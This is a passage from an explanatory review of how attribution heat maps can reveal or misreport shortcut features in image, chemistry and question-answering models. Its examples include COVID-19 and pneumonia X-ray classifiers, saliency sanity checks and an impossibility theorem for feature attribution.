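DeGrave and colleagues made the heat maps with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, so the models may have learned some real signs of disease. But the maps also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters or tokens that show which side of the body is left or right. Others highlighted arrows and annotations from the journal figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

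The maps also highlighted the shoulders in positive images, where they tended to touch the upper border. In negative images the shoulders were usually slightly lower.

The researchers then tested whether the models really used these features. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The models' outputs were log odds, which can be converted to probabilities:

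| Change to the image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | One in a million to about 50% |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | About 1 in 76,000 to 0.8% |

Swapping the marker greatly raised the negative image's score, but the positive image stayed clearly positive without its original marker. The reported *p*-values imply that none of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only about four in 1,000 raised the negative image's score as much. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the marker swap on 20 randomly chosen images and the shoulder change on another 20. Both changes again affected the output significantly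 more than random patches did.

They also trained two networks, one to redraw negative X-rays so that they looked positive and one to do the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, but they also often added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 models usually assigned a redrawn image to its new class. This suggests that the redrawing changed most of the features the models used, although it doesn't show how much each one mattered.

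Cropping the images to their central 75%, which removed text markers, did not improve performance on outside data. DeGrave suggests that the models had many redundant shortcuts and could rely on another when one was removed. Better data did improve performance. The researchers trained a model on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period, and it reached an external AUC of 0.80 with only about one-twentieth as many training images as the Valencia model above, which reached 0.70. The new model's heat maps concentrated more on the lungs but still showed some reliance on shortcuts.

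### Shortcuts that carried over to the external data

Markers looked different in each collection, so a rule based on them failed on the other dataset. The direction of the X-ray beam was also unreliable, because its correlation with the label reversed between datasets. In the first dataset, the beam passed from front to back in 26% of images in the positive collection and 40% of the negatives. In the Valencia data, it did so in 58% of positives and 5% of negatives.

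Other features, such as the patient's sex and aspects of positioning that did not depend on beam direction, had the same relationship with COVID-19 in both datasets. Men, for example, made up a larger share of the positive group in both. These features could also raise the external score, and DeGrave concludes that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance.

The size of that minority is uncertain. Patient sex can explain very little. In the first dataset, men were about 64% of patients in the positive collection and 56% of the negatives, so by the marker formula given earlier, a rule based only on sex would score about 54%. The figure for the Valencia data is almost the same. Positioning could be a stronger cue, but the study does not measure how much it contributes to the external score.

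### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana University's network. A model trained on pooled Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

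The pooled score did not show the problem, but testing each hospital separately did, without any outside data. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and only 0.733 on NIH images alone. Recognising the hospital helps a model rank patients when the test mixes a hospital with many cases and one with few, but not when all the patients come from the same hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

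Zech and colleagues then built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, keeping the overall pneumonia rate the same but varying the rate at each hospital. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on the pooled data and 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is strong evidence that the pneumonia models used hospital identity, and it did not involve attribution.

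The study's heat maps come from a different network, trained to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It correctly identified 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its maps highlighted the corners of the X-rays and the metal tokens that technicians place there. However, removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

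Later descriptions often blur the distinction between the hospital recogniser and the pneumonia classifier. The summary by Geirhos and colleagues, given earlier, treats them as one model. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an early use of saliency maps to show that models focus on laterality markers. The maps show that the markers reveal the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used them.

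The heat maps also did not lead the researchers to every difference between images. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department apart from those from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. The researchers had to look through the images themselves to notice that the emergency department's scanner, from another manufacturer, stored its X-rays with black and white reversed.

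### COVID-19 models trained on UK hospital data

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in models trained on hospital records instead of images collected online. They trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 UK centres, leaving out Leeds, and tested them on 11,204 X-rays from Leeds and 852 from Granada, Spain.

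AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 in Leeds and from 0.59 to 0.71 in Granada, although many of the original publications had reported AUCs above 0.90. The best design, Xception Net, scored 0.75 on held-out images from the training hospitals and 0.78 on external images from Leeds, so the Leeds test showed no sign of a shortcut. The researchers checked for shortcuts because earlier work, including the DeGrave study, had found them in COVID-19 models.

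Harkness and colleagues made heat maps for correct positive predictions by Xception Net. Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer gradient-based method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Harkness and colleagues say only that these features "possibly" represent shortcuts, and they did not test this by swapping or removing individual devices. A breathing tube is a plausible shortcut because, like a bedside X-ray, it indicates a very sick patient in any hospital.

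There was more evidence about beam direction. The beam passed from front to back in 83% of the positive training images and 65% of the negatives, and Xception Net gave more false positives on front-to-back images in the Leeds data. The Granada dataset has no front-to-back images, so this cue would be useless there. But its X-rays are also labelled positive only if a positive swab was taken within 24 hours, while the UK data allow up to several weeks. Either difference could explain the lower scores in Spain.

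The researchers also retrained the three best models on images cropped to a box around the lungs. Performance in Leeds fell slightly, which they attribute to the loss of annotations and other shortcuts outside the lungs. This is weaker evidence than the marker swap because cropping changes many things at once. Tubes and wires inside the box remained visible, and the new heat maps still highlighted them.

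### Skin images, tissue slides and vision-language models

Photographs of skin lesions often include rulers, ink or coloured stickers. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) describes a skin-cancer dataset in which about half of the benign images contain coloured patches, and reports that networks rely on the patches unless training discourages it. It gives a similar example from plant science, where models tend to use the growth medium around a plant instead of the plant itself.

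However, a highlighted object isn't always a shortcut. *CAMEO* (2026) found that GradCAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper-right corner of images in HAM10000, a public collection of magnified skin photographs. The paper's explanation is that GradCAM++ responds strongly to sharp edges. If that is right, the classifier may not have relied on the ruler. *CAMEO* set the attribution scores in that corner to zero before using the maps to create new training images. This kept the ruler out of the lesion masks but did not test whether the original classifier had used it.

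Researchers have also found shortcuts in medical models without using attribution. DeGrave recounts that one group marked patients' skin with surgical ink and compared the outputs of a commercial skin-cancer system before and after. Others compared subgroups of patients and found that models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing it.

For tissue slides, knowing which region influenced a model is often not enough to identify the feature it used. Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, points out that a tumour region may influence a model because of the size of its cell nuclei, the density of immune cells, the stain or a scanner artefact. A heat map would highlight the same region in each case. Stain and scanner effects are strong candidates for spurious features because they vary between hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image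 Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 large pathology models on slides from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. According to the review, this does not prove that a classifier uses information about the centre.

Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer, may hardly use the image. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested several attribution methods on such models, using 643 chest X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the abnormalities. No method placed more than 22% of its total score inside the outlines. In a separate test of one model on 637 X-rays, 3.7% of the attention fell inside boxes drawn around the findings, less than in boxes of the same kind placed elsewhere.

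Attribution for ordinary X-ray classifiers did much better than chance on the outlined images, so neither the images nor the scoring method caused the poor result. One of the tested vision-language models gave the same answers with and without the image 99.1% of the time, which suggests that the models' limited use of images explains at least part of the result. The attribution methods may also work badly on vision-language models. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) found a similar problem in a dermatology model, which still gave a diagnosis for 88% of 200 images with the lesion masked.

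Janizek and colleagues try to identify concepts instead of locations, because some features, such as the overall brightness of an image, don't correspond to any set of pixels. Their method measures how sensitive a model's output is to each of thousands of concepts described by words, such as colours or objects. In tests on artificial images whose features they controlled, the method's scores matched the real effects for six of eight pairs of features, but not for the two that concerned position, which heat maps are well suited to showing.

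### Perfect scores on the wrong atoms

Outside medical diagnosis, two studies used integrated gradients to find faults and then confirmed them by changing the inputs. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, studied networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Nobody knows the full rule for real binding, so the researchers invented 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group", and used them to label real molecules. They therefore knew which atoms a correct model should use.

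The networks classified held-out molecules almost perfectly. To check the attributions, the researchers calculated an *attribution-AUC*, which is roughly the probability that a relevant atom scores higher than an irrelevant one. For simple rules this was close to 1, but for complicated ones it was often between 0.6 and 0.8. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring. A network trained on this rule had a model AUC of 0.995 but an attribution-AUC of only 0.70.

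A low attribution-AUC could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that integrated gradients had explained the network badly. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules near the wrongly highlighted atoms. In one molecule, they inserted a carbon atom between the amine and the rest of the structure. The molecule still satisfied the three-group rule, but its score fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution-AUC.

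The researchers then tested a proposed rule for binding to ADRB2, a human protein, using 934 positive and 14,290 negative molecules. The rule required a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine. The network's AUC on held-out data was 1.0, but its attribution-AUC was 0.11, far below the 0.5 expected from random scores. The attributions consistently highlighted only the amine. Using this, they easily made a molecule that broke the rule but that the network still scored at 0.995.

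The study's labels came from invented rules, so it does not show that a working drug-discovery model had the same fault. The researchers also added blank molecules to the training data, half labelled positive and half negative, so that their baseline would score 0.5. In the 16-rule experiments, blank molecules made up two-thirds of each training batch. A developer checking an existing model would have to retrain it to do the same.

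Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier used integrated gradients to find another kind of fault in a chemistry network, a design error rather than a spurious feature. Several atoms in a molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. These scores led the researchers to investigate, and they found that the network's design did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

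### Questions answered from a few words

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues analysed networks that answer questions about photographs, tables and passages of text. For the photograph model, they kept the image fixed and used an empty question as the baseline, so the attributions covered only the words. Most of the attribution went to general words such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often received very little.

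The model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. Replacing the subject with an unrelated noun left the answer unchanged for 75.6% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly.

The model's normal accuracy was 61.1%. It kept more than half of that accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from the questions, and it was right about 27% of the time with no question. The model could often produce the right answer from just the image and the type of question.

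The attributions also helped the researchers predict which harmless changes would cause errors. They added phrases made from high-scoring words, such as "in not a lot of words", to the start of each question. Three such phrases together reduced accuracy to 19%. Three control phrases with similar meanings but low-scoring words, such as "tell me", reduced it only to 46.9%. This is good evidence that the attributions reflected what the model used.

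For a model that answered questions about tables, similar phrases cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. The model also used a shortcut to find the nation with the most gold medals. It selected the first row, which worked because the table was sorted by rank. On a set of altered tables, its accuracy fell to 23%.

Mudrakarta and colleagues had to leave out questions about photographs for which the model gave the same answer when the question was empty, because there was no change in the answer to attribute to the question's words. The model most clearly ignored the question in these cases, which they found by deleting the words.

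### How the faults came to light

| Model | What first raised the suspicion | What attribution marked | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, online and Spanish X-rays | Origin of the data, then a failed external test | Markers, annotations, edges, shoulders | Swapped markers and moved shoulders |
| Pneumonia | Failed external test | Features that identify the hospital | Changed pneumonia rates in the training data |
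| COVID-19, UK hospitals | Earlier studies | Tubes, wires, annotations | Cropped the images, with unclear results |
| Drug binding | Attribution scores | Irrelevant atoms | Altered molecules |
| Question answering | Attribution scores | General words | Altered questions |

In the three X-ray studies, the researchers already had a reason to suspect a shortcut, and attribution helped them work out what it might be. In the chemistry and question-answering studies, attribution raised the suspicion itself, and wrong explanations were easy to recognise. The chemists had written the rules themselves, and anyone who reads English can see that "how" should not matter more than "symmetrical". Medical images rarely offer such a clear standard, although some spurious features in other images are just as obvious, such as the copyright tag that heat maps revealed on photographs of horses.

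In most of these studies, researchers audited finished models or copies they had trained for the purpose. The studies show that attribution can help locate a fault, but not how often a development team would notice one during ordinary work.

Published cases also make attribution look more successful than it is, because researchers seldom report a search that found nothing. The COVID-19 literature is an exception. DeGrave and colleagues list several groups that trained models on badly confounded data, published heat maps for one to three X-rays and did not mention any shortcut. One of those groups had developed COVID-Net, a design whose performance also dropped sharply when DeGrave and colleagues trained it on similar data and tested it on data from elsewhere. That group's own model probably used shortcuts too, but three images were too few to tell whether its attribution method could have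 revealed them.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) observes that most attribution studies still examine images one at a time and assume that a person can see the shortcut. The published successes do not establish a detection rate without a count of the searches that failed.

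## When does a heat map misreport what the model uses?

A heat map can mislead a developer in three ways. It may look much the same whatever the model has learned. It may change with what the model has learned but highlight the wrong part of the image. It may also highlight the right part but, because it shows only locations, not reveal that the model is using a property of that part, such as its sharpness or contrast.

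### Maps that barely depend on the model

If a heat map shows what a model has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. The other trains a new copy of the network on shuffled labels, so that nothing in an image predicts its label.

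For the weight test, the researchers took Inception v3, a network that recognises everyday objects, and randomised its weights in 17 stages from the output layer back to the input, drawing new maps after each stage. For the label test, they trained small networks on pictures of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training images right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and these networks did no better than chance on new ones.

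Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map to add pixel detail, failed in the same way. Both failing methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

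Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird in one test photograph was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, so the correlation between the original and new signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer was random, and reported that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights.

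The outline survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. Suppose the baseline is black, a white marker has a pixel value of 1.0, and the lung beside it has a value of 0.2. In an untrained network, the gradients for both areas are random and about equally large. The marker's scores are therefore five times the size of the lung's on average, and the marker stands out on the map even though the network has learned nothing. Software that displays only the size of each score makes this worse because it discards the sign, which is the part that depends most on the model.

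A method that passes these tests produces heat maps that depend on the model's training, but it may still give high scores to features that didn't help the model fit its training data.

### Watermarks that did not predict the label

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can distinguish a learned shortcut from a harmless object. They collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The last version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data, and tested them all on all three. The average AUCs were:

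| Watermarks in training | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded data performed much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label, which shows that they had learned a shortcut. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three tests.

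The researchers then made maps with integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, a gradient-based SHAP method, and deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backprop. For each map, they divided the average size of the scores in the watermark's position by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 1 for images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it in all three groups of networks, including those trained only on images without watermarks.

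Across the five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%. The confounded networks gave slightly higher ratios than the balanced ones, but the difference is far too small for a developer to recognise a shortcut from how strongly the map marks it. The networks trained without watermarks gave the highest ratios.

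Clark and colleagues also retrained the networks on the same photographs with the colour values reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The networks performed about as well as before. But adding the bright watermark now lowered the share of attribution in its area under the SHAP method and the ε-rule of LRP, and in two of the three training conditions under integrated gradients. Multiplying by the input explains this well, since a white pixel is now zero. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still highlighted the watermark, probably because they respond to its edges.

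A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images, using 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, the researchers darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened or brightened equal shares of both. The confounded networks' AUC fell from 0.968 on confounded data to 0.643 on balanced data. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution that went to lightness, rather than hue or saturation, rose for bright test images and fell for dark ones in all three groups of networks.

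Some of the scores that the maps gave to harmless watermarks may still be accurate. The study compares the maps with whether the watermark predicted the label, but a model can depend on a feature that predicts nothing. The networks trained without watermarks reached 0.898 on clean images and 0.871 on balanced ones, so the watermark evidently affected their predictions, and an accurate map might give it some weight.

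The balanced networks may have had a good reason to use the watermark. Suppose pixel A records the brightness of a dog's fur plus the brightness of the watermark, and pixel B records only the watermark. The model can recover the fur's brightness by calculating A − B. Statisticians call B a *suppressor* because it removes noise from A but does not predict the animal on its own. An accurate attribution would mark B, and a developer who then forced the model to ignore B would make the model worse.

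The study is also limited because it used a single type of network and default settings, and did not test Grad-CAM or plain gradients. It took the absolute value of every score, which removed the signs that had distinguished trained from random networks in the 2018 tests. A signed comparison might have separated the confounded and balanced networks better, because the watermark counted as evidence for "dog" only in the confounded data.

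A bright, sharp-edged object on a heat map is weak evidence of a shortcut by itself. Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore re-examine earlier successes, including the well-known discovery of a copyright tag on photographs of horses. This objection applies less to findings also supported by changing the input, such as the marker swaps used to test the COVID-19 models, because the effect of a swap on the output does not depend on any map.

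### Maps that mark the wrong place

The usual way to check whether a heat map highlights the right area is to compare it with an expert's outline of the disease. Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, describes one such comparison, which a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022. The team tested seven attribution methods on ten common findings in chest X-rays, and all seven did worse than radiologists.

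Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a separate set to show how well people do at the same task. The seven methods were Grad-CAM, two of its variants, integrated gradients, LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that measures contributions against a baseline. The team used two scores:

- *Intersection over union* is the area that the map and the reference outline share, divided by the area that either covers. If a lesion fills 2% of an image and the map highlights 8%, including the whole lesion, the score is 2/8, or 0.25.
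- *Hit rate* is the share of maps whose single highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline.

Grad-CAM on the DenseNet121 network generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, it was still 24% below the radiologists on intersection over union and 29% below on hit rate. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% and 66% respectively. Maps were least accurate for small, elongated or irregular findings, which is consistent with the coarse grid Grad-CAM uses. *XBench* (2025), a later test of seven vision-language models, found that they also located small and diffuse lesions poorly.

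The reference outlines are uncertain. For two findings, a partly collapsed lung and airspaces filled with fluid or other material, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference more than the outlines from the second group of radiologists did. The comparison also favored these radiologists, because they knew which findings were present, whereas the maps depended on the networks' predictions.

For someone looking for shortcuts, the larger problem is that an outline shows where the disease is, while an attribution method is supposed to show what the model used. For the collapsed-lung models that relied on chest drains, an accurate map would mark the drain and score badly against an outline of the collapsed lung. A map that marked the lung would score well but hide the model's reliance on the drain. Poor overlap may therefore mean that the map is accurately showing a fault in the model.

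The networks detected medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only about 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse for thin tubes, or the networks may have partly recognised the kind of patient who has tubes. Rajpurkar's team acknowledged that it could not tell whether the models or the attribution methods were at fault.

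### High overlap without looking at the patient

Good overlap can be misleading too. The New Indian Express describes an audit of four vision-language models by researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy and accepted for the 2026 meeting of MICCAI, a major medical-imaging conference. The audit compared heat maps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 with regions that radiologists had marked on thousands of public chest X-rays. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with those regions, followed by MedGemma's.

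According to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), the audit used three public datasets and an additional sample of patients with a collapsed lung. It also compared the models' maps with simple anatomical templates, which most studies of overlap don't do. The templates were made from averaged data and mark where a finding usually appears, without using the patient's image. On typical cases, the models' maps were no more accurate than the templates. For example, an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map can score well by marking that place on every patient. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed localisation that depended on the image only on unusual cases.

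The models also located findings less accurately when the researchers removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, suggested that the models may produce a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heat map. If so, the heat map is poor evidence of what led to the diagnosis.

Two radiologists also rated maps for 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's, the reverse of the automatic ranking. The researchers think radiologists may find a broader map more useful because they look at the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. That preference is sensible for a tool that assists a radiologist, but neither the radiologists' ratings nor the overlap scores measure what a model used.

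Covering part of the image gives more direct evidence of what the model uses. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), researchers covered the region that radiologists had marked and recorded how often the model's answer changed. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 43% of its 53 answers. When they covered a corner instead, it kept its answer in 92.5% of cases, so the changes were mostly due to losing the marked region. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none of its 79 answers when the marked region was covered. Unless the rest of the image contained the same evidence, an accurate heat map for those answers should not highlight that region.

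An attribution method can also fail to highlight the right region when the model does use it. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) uses causal checks to choose its test questions, which makes it easier to tell when a bad score is due to the map. In tests of 11 attribution methods on six models, existing methods often missed the evidence the models used. The paper's own method, MedFocus, did much better. It alters one anatomical region at a time and measures the effect on the output, so it is close to an intervention test.

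A heat map can also score poorly because of the model. In *Attention Without Grounding*, additional training raised the hit rate of raw attention maps from 7.2% to 42.9%. The attribution method stayed the same, so the low initial hit rate was at least partly due to the model.

### Features that have no location

Blur, contrast and overall brightness are properties of the whole image. A model can use any of them as a shortcut to recognise a scanner or a hospital, but a heat map can only show them as highlighted locations.

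Suppose a model's output is the average brightness of a 224 × 224 X-ray. Each pixel contributes its brightness divided by 50,176, the number of pixels, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives exactly these values. The heat map is therefore a copy of the X-ray, brightest over the bones and any metal marker. Every attribution is correct, and the attributions add up to the model's output. But a developer would probably conclude that the model relies on the ribs, when it is actually responding to the exposure setting.

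A model that relies on blur would cause a similar mistake. Blur shows up at edges, so a map might outline the heart and diaphragm, which are both plausible places to look for disease.

Networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but heat maps for this task are harder to check because nobody can outline the correct region in advance. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests eight methods by checking whether the network can identify race from only the most highly scored part of each image, and whether removing that part makes the network misidentify race.

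When the region covered 30% of the image, only RISE succeeded on both counts. RISE runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the score high. Like LIME, it needs only the model's outputs.

A good method can fail such a test. If the evidence for race is spread over the whole X-ray, many regions could each be enough to identify it, and removing any one of them would leave plenty of evidence. Zech and colleagues' hospital recogniser, for example, could identify the hospital from most small regions of an image. RISE's success suggests that at least some regions mattered more than others and that the other seven methods missed them. However, a network may also make mistakes on an image with 30% removed simply because it has never seen such an image.

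Even RISE doesn't show which property of a region a network uses. A map might show that the network uses the upper chest to identify race, but the network could be responding to bone density, soft tissue, contrast or how the technician set the exposure. Konate and colleagues advise caution because networks may sometimes use low-level image features and no one has a correct map to compare against. A developer can test for a whole-image feature by changing it everywhere, for example by giving all the images the same contrast, and checking whether the output changes.

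### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The failures described so far come from experiments, so a better method might avoid them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular methods cannot, in general, reliably show whether a model's output changes when one feature changes by a limited amount. An example of such a change is making a watermark's pixels slightly lighter or darker.

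The theorem covers methods that have the completeness property described earlier and are linear. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

A one-feature example shows the difficulty. Let the feature be the brightness of a marker, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. With only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution as the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Now compare two models:

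- Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. The attribution is 1, but slightly changing the marker's brightness has no effect.
- Model B's output falls from 0 to −1 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.6, then rises steeply, passing 0 at 0.8 and reaching 1 at full brightness. The attribution is 0, but slightly changing the marker's brightness has a large effect.

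Anyone who took a high attribution to mean "sensitive" would be wrong about both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, a model exists that has both. The attribution alone therefore cannot distinguish a model that is sensitive to the feature from one that is not. In symbols, any rule for deciding from the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

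Here, sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, both measured for the worst-case model. Flipping a coin achieves 50% on each, and no rule based on the attribution can raise one above 50% without the other falling below it.

The proof further assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes in question, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions like models A and B, which ReLU networks can represent. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

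Whether a heat map is misleading also depends on whether developers want to know the effect of removing a feature or of changing it slightly. Those looking for shortcuts often care more about removal. Removing the marker entirely would lower model A's output from 1 to 0, which matches the attribution of 1. But with several features, even a complete attribution may not match the effect of removing a feature. In the capped model from earlier, integrated gradients gives the marker 0.5, although removing it alone changes nothing and removing it together with the lesion lowers the score by 1.

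The theorem also concerns the worst case, and training does not produce arbitrary models. To test whether the theorem matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked whether the attributions predicted which features the output was sensitive to. They measured the actual sensitivity by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

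The image result is less relevant to shortcuts than it sounds, because the researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature. A single pixel rarely matters much, but a marker contains hundreds of pixels that change together. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a related conclusion for much simpler functions, showing that separate scores for each feature can fail even when there is only one group of correlated features. In the capped model, for example, removing either the lesion or the marker alone changes the output by 0, but removing both changes it by 1. No two separate scores can add up to match all three results, but a single score for the pair can. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

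### Heat maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept all of this and reply that a heat map is still useful if it suggests what to test next, even if it proves nothing. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, take roughly this position, treating heat maps as a warning signal before deployment that complements an analysis of the model's errors. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend testing, by defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly with the feature changed. This can outperform many more complicated attribution methods, but someone has to choose the feature first, and a map can help with that choice.

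Some of the earlier cases support the defenders. In the question-answering study, phrases made from highly scored words caused far more errors than similar phrases made from low-scoring words. Integrated gradients did much better than guessing there, even though the theorem applies to it. The chemists also used attributions to find molecules that their networks would misclassify.

A heat map should help a developer form better hypotheses than they could without it. Several methods in the watermark study produced maps that closely resembled the output of an edge detector. If a map marks every bright or sharp object in an X-ray, a developer could list the same possible spurious features by looking at the X-ray. A developer can check for this by redrawing the map for a copy of the network with random weights, or for a model trained on images without the marker. If the marker is just as prominent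 in the new map, the original gave little reason to suspect that the model uses it.

The defenders' reply also works only for features that the map marks. The developer can rule out a false lead with one intervention test, but if the map misses a shortcut, the developer has nothing to test. For example, input gradients miss the marker in the capped model. A developer who approves a model because its heat maps look sensible is still relying on them as proof.

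## Can attribution reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects?

In the X-ray audits described earlier, the researchers distrusted the data before they made a heat map. A developer without that suspicion will find a spurious feature only if it stands out on the map and they realise that it shouldn't matter. Researchers test whether this happens by planting a shortcut in a model and showing the model's explanations to people who don't know about the shortcut.

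### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known positive result comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs they had chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

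They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME explanations for the same ten pictures.

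| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but the conditions were favourable. Ribeiro and colleagues had made the classifier faulty on purpose, and both of its errors suggested that it relied on snow. Nearly half the students guessed the shortcut without any explanation. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Because everyone judged a faulty classifier, a student who distrusted all classifiers would have seemed as perceptive as one who understood the maps.

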